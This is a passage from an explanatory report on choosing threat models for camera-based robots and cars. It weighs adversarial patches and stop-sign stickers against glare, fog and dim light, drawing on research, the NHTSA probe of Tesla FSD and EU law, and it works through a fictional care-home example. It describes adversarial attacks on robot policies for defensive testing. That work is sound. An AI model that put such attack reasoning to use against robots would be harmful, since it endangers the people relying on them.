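| Indistinguishable perturbation | Nobody can tell the altered input from the original | None found | Invisible changes to the camera's pixels |
| Content-preserving perturbation | The altered input keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter | The owner's own cabinet, recoloured |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to people | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards | A picture of flowers on the table, or a lamp turned off |
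| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spam email that still advertises its product | A mug with any pattern that people will still drink from |
| Unconstrained input | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face | A square of coloured noise while nobody is home |

Most defence research in 2018 roughly assumed the first category, yet Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product whose attacker would need it. To show what the assumption leaves out, they tested a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist small pixel changes. The defence failed completely when they altered only the background and left the digit readable. Drawing a line across the image in a random direction also caused errors, after a median of six tries.

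A patch on a robot's table avoids their main objection because it need not be invisible, but its category depends on who might see it before the robot does. Coloured noise is good enough if no person will see it first. In an occupied kitchen, the patch would need to look more like the natural-looking pictures in *Hidden in Plain Sight*.

### Knocking over the stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues question why an attacker who wanted to make automated cars crash would use an optimised sticker, when they could put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. These attacks take no knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign over works in any light and from any angle. A sticker takes expertise, and the drives past real signs with four commercial cars suggest that it may not transfer to the car's own model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so manufacturers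 must make their cars cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks them.

They make a similar point about licence plates. A pattern that makes a traffic camera misread a plate does little for the driver if a person then reviews the photograph. Fake mud or a retractable cover hides the plate from both the camera and the reviewer.

People who want to interfere with a robot can also use simple methods. In San Francisco in 2023, people placed traffic cones on driverless taxis to stop them, which required no access to the cars' software. A visitor who wants the cup-fetching robot to fail can hide the cup, put tape over the camera or pull out the plug.

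The argument is strongest when the attacker wants a single failure and doesn't mind being noticed. It weakens for an attacker who needs stealth. Human drivers see a bagged sign as well, and one of them will probably report it. Gilmer and colleagues themselves grant that a less noticeable attack may last longer before anyone detects it. If $\lambda$ automated cars pass each hour, and an attack works on a share $p$ of them and stays up for $T$ hours, the number of cars affected is

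$$\lambda\,p\,T$$

Suppose ten automated cars pass each hour. A bag that works on all of them but comes off after two hours affects 20 cars. A sticker that works on only one car in twenty but stays up for a month affects about 360. The sticker also doesn't affect human drivers, which matters to an attacker who wants to discredit automated cars.

Gilmer and colleagues mention deniability as another advantage. Tape over a camera is plainly deliberate, while a picture left on a table could be innocent. Turning off a lamp could also look innocent, and it doesn't require an optimiser. An attacker who cares mostly about deniability may therefore prefer to change an ordinary variable such as lighting rather than use a patch.

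An attacker has the most reason to use a patch when the goal is to control the robot rather than stop it. A bag or a piece of tape over the camera can stop the robot from fetching a cup, but it can't make the robot carry the cup to the edge of the table and let go. A patch might, and no equally simple substitute comes to mind. But the patch may well not work, because researchers have demonstrated control less well than the other effects of patches. Even with access to the policy's weights, Yang and colleagues usually failed to steer their simulated agent to the attacker's destination.

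Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of its reasoning. His co-authors suggested that a model which errs on a larger share of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the share hardly matters for security if the errors are easy to find, repeat reliably and occur in many models at once. He also thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker is never present or always present. He cites an image-classification comparison in which one defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. For a robot, the corresponding rate is $q$, the share of errands on which somebody has placed a patch.

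### Evidence from phishing and spam

Experiments can't measure $q$, but attackers have targeted other machine-learning systems for years. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that these attackers mostly use simple tricks.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They also studied a security company's detector for phishing pages, which are websites that imitate a known company to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a smaller set that they examined closely, they found decades-old tricks. According to a case summary on PromptRiskDB, an online collection of attacks on AI systems, these tricks included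 23 blurred logos and 20 cropped ones, and other parts of the phishing detection system still caught the pages.

A 2021 contest suggests why attackers might not bother with optimisation. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of a black-box attack by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's own time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included human effort.

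They also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who wrote that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious mark in common, not optimising an adversarial example. The need for variety would limit a patch that one expert designs and many people print, since a manufacturer that obtains one copy can look for the same pattern everywhere.

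All of this makes widespread gradient attacks before 2023 less likely, but it can't rule them out. On their poster, Apruzzese and colleagues call for better forensics and acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. Their phishing sample also contains only cases that left the detector uncertain, so it would probably miss a page that an attacker had optimised until the detector confidently passed it.

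It is also unclear how closely phishing resembles sabotaging a robot. Outsiders usually can't see inside a commercial phishing detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detectors, and adds that their operators don't let outsiders query them. Neither obstacle protects a robot that runs a public model such as OpenVLA, because an attacker can download the weights and test patches at home. But if criminals who earn a steady income by fooling a detector still just crop the logo, a visitor with a grudge seems unlikely to spend weeks optimising an image to fool a household robot.

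### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Camera-based systems can fail on the road without an attacker. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating crashes of Tesla cars in poor visibility. The cars were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that monitors the road using only cameras and requires the driver to stay ready to take over.

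NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD began with four crash reports. By 18 March 2026, when the agency closed the first stage, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its closing record, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists glare and airborne obscurants, such as dust, as conditions in which the cameras' performance drops badly. The agency was also checking whether six other crashes belonged with the nine, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026).

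NHTSA is asking whether FSD notices when conditions such as glare degrade its cameras' view, and whether it warns the driver in time. This alleged defect is narrower than poor vision in glare. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the condition, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These were failures of the whole system, including the human who was supposed to catch the error. Few of the stop-sign attacks have caused a failure of the whole system on a real car.

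Tesla has since updated the software that detects a degraded view. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July 2026, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation". It counts a condition as reduced visibility only if the car can't correct for it. A footnote explains that headlights may deal with darkness, and exposure compensation with light shining into the camera. Because the investigation concerns conditions the car can't correct for, the nine crashes provide little evidence about how a robot would perform in a kitchen that is merely dim.

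NHTSA also asks how far away Tesla's FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how severe each condition was if Tesla measured it. This tests the system at different levels of difficulty without an attacker, and the distances would help the agency judge whether a driver gets enough warning.

Most of the answers were due on 12 August 2026, and NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September for one of them. The investigation is now an engineering analysis, a step the agency must take before it can seek a recall. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described it that way and put the number of cars at 3,203,754. NHTSA has therefore raised a serious concern about FSD but has not yet established a defect.

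The same article describes a crash that is hard to classify. Just before midnight on 13 October, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in California and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at impact, or that the flares or darkness had affected the cameras. The cause might be poor visibility, an unusual road layout, a sleeping driver or all three.

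### From crash counts to rates

Nine crashes are enough to prove that a problem can occur, but they don't give a rate. To find out whether poor visibility makes FSD more dangerous, an analyst needs to know how far the cars drove in it. If $k$ of $K$ crashes happened during $m$ of $M$ miles, the relative risk is

$$\frac{k/m}{(K-k)/(M-m)}$$

Suppose that 9 of 100 crashes happened in glare, fog or dust. If the cars drove 3% of their miles in those conditions, the crash rate there was about 3.2 times the rate elsewhere. If they drove 20% of their miles in those conditions, it was about 0.4 times the rate elsewhere, perhaps because drivers pay more attention when they can't see well.

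NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode. This would give an overall crash rate for FSD but not the rate in poor visibility, because the request doesn't separate miles in fog from miles in sunshine. NHTSA also believes that the crash count may be too low for part of the period, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes. The public knows even less, because the federal crash records described in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) contain redactions.

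A crash record also leaves out every time FSD lost sight of the road and the driver took over. These are policy failures that an engineer would want to count. The cup-fetching robot has no driver to take over, so a similar failure would more often end with a broken cup.

Attacks are even harder to count, because somebody has to recognise them first. Glare is visible in a crash video, but an optimised picture of flowers looks ordinary, so the owner would probably conclude that the robot is clumsy. An investigator who had the robot's camera recordings could replay them with the picture replaced by an ordinary one of the same size. If the robot then chose normal actions, and did so with other ordinary pictures in the same place, the optimised pattern would be a likely cause.

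A short history without attacks doesn't prove much. If no event occurs in $N$ robot-years, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about $3/N$. For 10,000 household robots that worked for a year with no confirmed patch attack, the limit is 3 attacks per 10,000 robots a year. If owners recognise only one attack in ten, it rises to 3 per 1,000, which would allow 3,000 attacks a year on a million robots. Both limits assume that the rate stays the same. Unlike glare, attacks may well become more common once robots are in many homes and can open doors or carry medicine, as attackers take more interest in them.

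Road records may also be a poor guide to homes. Cars drive through low sun and fog, and past thousands of strangers, any of whom could tamper with a sign. A household robot mostly encounters lamps, reflections and people its owner has let in, who could disable it more easily by unplugging it than by optimising a patch. It also moves slowly, so it may get a second look at a cup, whereas a car would already have hit something. NHTSA could start from carmakers' crash reports, but few owners would report a dropped cup. A manufacturer that wants failure rates for kitchens will have to log failures itself, along with the light level and the number of successful errands.

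## How to choose a threat model

Until a manufacturer has logs showing how often the robot works in dim light and how often somebody leaves an adversarial patch in its view, a tester has to estimate both. Rough estimates are often good enough, because the tester only needs to know whether another plausible figure would change the choice of test.

Suppose a company that runs care homes plans to let cup-fetching robots bring residents their drinks, on 1,000 trips a day across all its homes. (The company and its figures are fictional.) Its tester could choose a threat model in seven steps:

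1. State the decision that the test will inform, and which result would change it. The company might fit night lights if dim light causes more than two extra failures a day.
2. List the conditions in which the robots will work, with the share of trips in each. Light meters in a few homes would supply the shares for lighting. The tester should also log the brightness of the robots' images, since automatic exposure can make a dim room look normal.
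3. List the people who can get near the robots, what they might want and what they are able to do.
4. Set the changes that each person could make, and what those changes would cost in money, skill and risk of discovery.
5. Choose sampled conditions, searched conditions or both.
6. Measure failed tasks and the harm that each failure does.
7. Report how hard the search tried, including the number of rollouts, any use of gradients, the rule for stopping and the hours of human work.

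### Who might interfere, and how

Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who studies an attack for security reasons should be able to give at least one realistic example of its use. For the care homes, the list of people might look like this:

| Person | Possible motive | Easiest method | Use for an optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Dislikes the robot | Put a blanket over it | Almost none |
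| Visitor | A prank | Hide the cups | Almost none |
| Night worker | Wants to show that robots can't replace staff | Leave the lights off | Some, if the robot must also fail by day |
| Outsider | Wants to discredit the company | Send the same picture to every home | Considerable |

A night worker who leaves the lights off raises the share of trips the robot makes in the dark, without having to search for a harmful condition. She doesn't change how often the robot fails on a dark trip. A graded lighting test already measures that failure rate, so the tester only has to estimate how many extra dark trips she could cause.

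The threat model for the outsider also has to state who moves first. If the outsider must finish the patch before the manufacturer trains the next version of the policy, the manufacturer can collect copies and train against them. Gilmer and colleagues consider this a significant advantage for the defender. But if the robots run a public model that the manufacturer rarely updates, the outsider moves second. The tester should then attack the version that the care homes use, with full access to its weights.

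Some limits on the attacker make a test pointless. For example, if the attacker may do anything, they can unplug the robot, and every policy fails. Gilmer and colleagues recommend threat models in which no practical attack or defence always succeeds. The tester might allow the outsider one placemat-sized sheet of paper, lying where staff would plausibly put it, and a thousand simulated rollouts to design it.

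### What to sample and what to search

Sampling conditions works well for changes that nobody chooses, because the tester can weight each failure rate by how often the condition occurs. Searching for conditions that make the robot fail is useful when somebody could choose the condition. It is also useful for finding failures that the company wants to know about even if they are rare, such as a robot not noticing a resident's hand beside a hot drink.

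A tester who plans to use both random sampling and adversarial search should sample first, because random conditions take little effort to test and provide a baseline for the search. If random pictures on the table already cause more failures than the company can accept, the company doesn't need to optimise an adversarial picture before it acts.

The search budget matters because a weak search can make a policy look safe. Gilmer and colleagues cite later work that found 18 proposed defences to be weaker than first reported. A tester can show how the result depends on the budget by reporting the worst failure rate found after 10, 100 and 1,000 rollouts. If the rate is still rising at the end, a longer search would probably find a higher one.

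Another warning sign is what Gilmer and colleagues call *hardness inversion*, where a stronger attacker appears to do less harm than a weaker one. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so such a result suggests that the search missed stronger attacks. For example, on LIBERO's Spatial suite, FastWAM succeeded slightly more often with one of the optimised patches than with a random one. The gap could be chance, but the optimised result is clearly not the worst case.

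The tester should score whether the robot finishes its task, because counting missed detections can greatly exaggerate an attack's effect. Wang and colleagues, who tested printed attacks on four commercial cars, calculated how often published attacks would succeed against a car that remembers the signs it has seen. Some attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% by the older measures fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had the detector's weights. The tester should also record what each failure did, so that a glass of water delivered late doesn't count the same as hot tea spilled in a resident's lap.

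### Comparing the two risks

The company can put ordinary conditions and attacks on the same scale by estimating the harm that each causes in a year:

$$\text{ordinary risk} = \text{exposure} \times \text{added failure} \times \text{harm}$$

$$\text{attack risk} = \text{attempts} \times \text{success} \times \text{harm}$$

Exposure is the number of trips a year under the condition, and added failure is how much the condition raises the failure rate. Attempts is the number of trips a year on which somebody attacks the robot, and success is the share of those trips that fail because of the attack. Harm is the average harm from one such failure.

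Suppose 5% of the 1,000 daily trips are in dim light, and dim light raises the failure rate from 10% to 18%. The company can expect 4 extra failures a day, or 1,460 a year.

Suppose somebody leaves one patch a year in a care home, and it affects 20 trips before a cleaner throws it away. All 20 trips fail, but 10% would have failed without the patch, so its success rate is 90% and it causes 18 extra failures a year. The patch is therefore a greater risk than dim light only if each failure it causes is more than about 81 times as harmful.

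The figure of one patch a year is a guess. Changing it has a large effect:

| Patches left | Extra failures a year | Harm per patch failure needed to match dim light |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 1.8 | 811 times as much |
| One a year | 18 | 81 times |
| One a month | 216 | 6.8 times |
| One a week | 936 | 1.6 times |
| 100 a year | 1,800 | 0.8 times |

If an adversarial patch appears once a year, the company should start with lighting unless patches can cause much more serious failures. If one appears every week, it should start with patches even if the failures they cause are only somewhat more serious.

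The lighting estimate is also uncertain, but much less so than the attempt rate. If the tester measured the 10% and 18% failure rates on 500 independent trips each, the 95% interval for the added failure would run from about 3.7 to 12.3 points. The break-even figure for one patch a year would then be between 38 and 125 times. More test trips would narrow that range, but they wouldn't improve the estimate of the attempt rate, which could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The tester might learn more by asking staff what people leave on the tables.

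If staff would recognise a patch attack and saw none in a year, the 95% upper limit on the attack rate would be about three a year. Even at that rate, each patch failure would have to be 27 times as harmful as a failure in dim light for patches to matter as much as dim light.

The harm assigned to each failure can matter as much as the attempt rate. Suppose a late or missing drink counts as 1 unit of harm and a scald as 1,000. If dim light causes only missing drinks, one patch a year does as much total harm as dim light when 8% of patch failures are scalds. But if 1% of dim-light failures are also scalds, their average harm rises to about 11 units, and 89% of patch failures would have to be scalds to match it. A tester who assumes that only attacks cause serious accidents could therefore choose the wrong threat model.

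Yearly totals also don't show whether many failures happen on the same day. If the outsider gets the same patch into every home for one day, it causes 900 extra failures. That is fewer than dim light causes in a year, but staff can bring four missing drinks by hand and probably can't bring 900 in one day. Each failure does more harm when so many happen at once, so the company should calculate this case separately.

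It sometimes makes sense to address a smaller risk first because the remedy takes little effort. For example, if staff cleared the tables before each round of drinks, they would remove most adversarial patches, along with ordinary pictures that can also confuse a robot.

### Controls for a fair comparison

These calculations depend on failure rates that really come from the light or the patch. Several other things can raise a failure rate, and each control helps rule one out:

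| Control | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| A blank patch of the same size in the same place | The patch only hides something the robot needs to see |
| A random patch in the same place | Any unfamiliar pattern would do as much harm |
| Random light from the range that the search may use | The range is harmful throughout, and the search adds little |
| Equal search budgets | One attack looks stronger because it had more tries |
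| Repeats of the unchanged condition, with as many tries as the search | The robot would have failed by chance |
| Fresh episodes for the final score | The search picked a condition that was merely unlucky |
| Both locked and automatic exposure | The camera corrected the change, or the test left out a correction that the real camera makes |
| Confidence intervals | The difference comes from too few trials or tasks |
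| A check on a real robot | The failure exists only in the simulator |

Repeating the unchanged condition matters most when a search can retry each episode until the robot fails, as in the lamp attack by Li and colleagues. Fresh episodes are needed even when the search must choose one setting for all episodes. Suppose light has no effect, the robot fails 10% of the time, and a search tries 300 light settings on 20 episodes each. By chance alone, the robot will usually fail six or seven of the 20 episodes under the worst setting, or 30% to 35%. On several hundred fresh episodes with that setting, it would fail about 10% of the time.

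Equal budgets are hard to arrange when the attacks differ. A thousand rollouts can search the six numbers that describe a spotlight far more thoroughly than they can search thousands of pixels without gradients. The tester can give both attacks the same computing time and human hours, then show how each improves as the budget grows. If the spotlight search levels off early while the patch search is still improving, the patch's final score is a less reliable estimate of the true worst case.

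To predict missed drinks, the company needs the test result with automatic exposure on. If the robot fails only when exposure is locked, it relies on the camera to correct for changes in lighting.

Intervals also help the tester decide how many trials to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 18%, the tester needs about 300 independent trips in each light. With only ten trips in each, the tester would almost certainly miss it. If all the trips involve the same few cups and tables, the tester needs more trips.

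Most of this work can happen in a simulator, but the tester should then run the unchanged condition, the random baseline and the worst condition found by the search on a real robot. Alternating between them in one session prevents a slow change, such as a loosening camera mount, from affecting only one condition. Someone who doesn't know which condition was used can score each trip from a photograph of the table taken at the end of it.

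When an attack has no effect, the test needs a control, because the tester may have built the attack badly. Before testing commercial cars, Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks and tried them on the original detectors at the original distances. Their versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain why most of the attacks failed on the cars.

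### How standards and law divide the task

Standards for road vehicles separate accidents from attacks. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault or an attack, such as a camera that can't see when it faces a low sun, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. A malicious sticker on a stop sign fits better with cybersecurity, even though the attacker doesn't break into the car's computers. The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, covers attacks, so it can help a tester describe an attacker but not estimate how often a robot will have to work with the lights off.

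Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes a similar division. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their vulnerabilities, and names adversarial examples as one such attack. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4 as covering unintended causes and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones.

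On that reading, a lamp that burns out falls under paragraph 4 of Article 15, and a lamp that the night worker turns off to sabotage the robot may fall under paragraph 5, although the room is equally dark. The same lighting results could be used for both cases, with a separate estimate of how often each cause occurs. It is less clear whether poor performance in the dark counts as an exploited vulnerability, since the article doesn't define "vulnerability".

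Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no pass mark and doesn't specify whether a manufacturer should sample test conditions or search for ones that cause failures. Technical standards are meant to supply such details. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act regulates whole AI systems, whereas machine-learning research mostly tests models. Counting a robot's failed trips is therefore closer to testing what the Act regulates than counting misread images is.

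A cybersecurity certificate can replace some of this evidence. Nolte and colleagues explain that a system certified under the EU's Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only as far as the certificate covers them. If it covers only passwords and software updates, the manufacturer still has to show that the robot can cope with a printed patch.

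Article 15 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to robots that count as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to the part of the Act's annex for products regulated mainly by their own sector's law. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Under the law's final text, published by the Council of the EU, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself the machine. A system that stops the arm when a resident reaches for the cup is a more obvious candidate for these requirements than one that only finds the cup.

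The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers some attacks. According to the law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), manufacturers must design machinery so that unauthorised interference does not create a hazardous situation, and foreseeable misuse will include malicious acts by third parties. A patch that makes a robot swing its arm into a resident would create such a hazard, but one that makes it miss a cup would be unlikely to.

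In January, industry groups asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity clauses, partly because the relevant standards were not expected until late 2026 (CECIMO, *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation*, 2026). The omnibus did not postpone them.

The omnibus delays the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises it for leaving machinery without equivalent AI-specific duties until 2028, but the gap is smaller than the article suggests because the duties for those other products are delayed too. Machinery will fall behind them only if the Commission's new requirements are late or weaker. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines comply. But the article objects that standards can't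 create protections that the law doesn't guarantee, and the omnibus cites late standards as one reason for its delays.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) judges risk with a method that resembles the formula for ordinary conditions. The Commission must combine the probability and severity of harm when it decides which kinds of machinery need special checks before sale. It must consider how often and how long people are exposed to the hazard, how many could be hurt and whether the harm is reversible. Records of accidents and serious near misses also count, so a care home's log of spilled drinks could be useful beyond the company.

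The same regulation excludes motor vehicles, machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and many appliances intended for domestic use. A cup-fetching robot in a care home might therefore count as machinery while a similar one sold for private kitchens does not. A manufacturer should find out which law applies to its robot before setting the pass mark in step 1.
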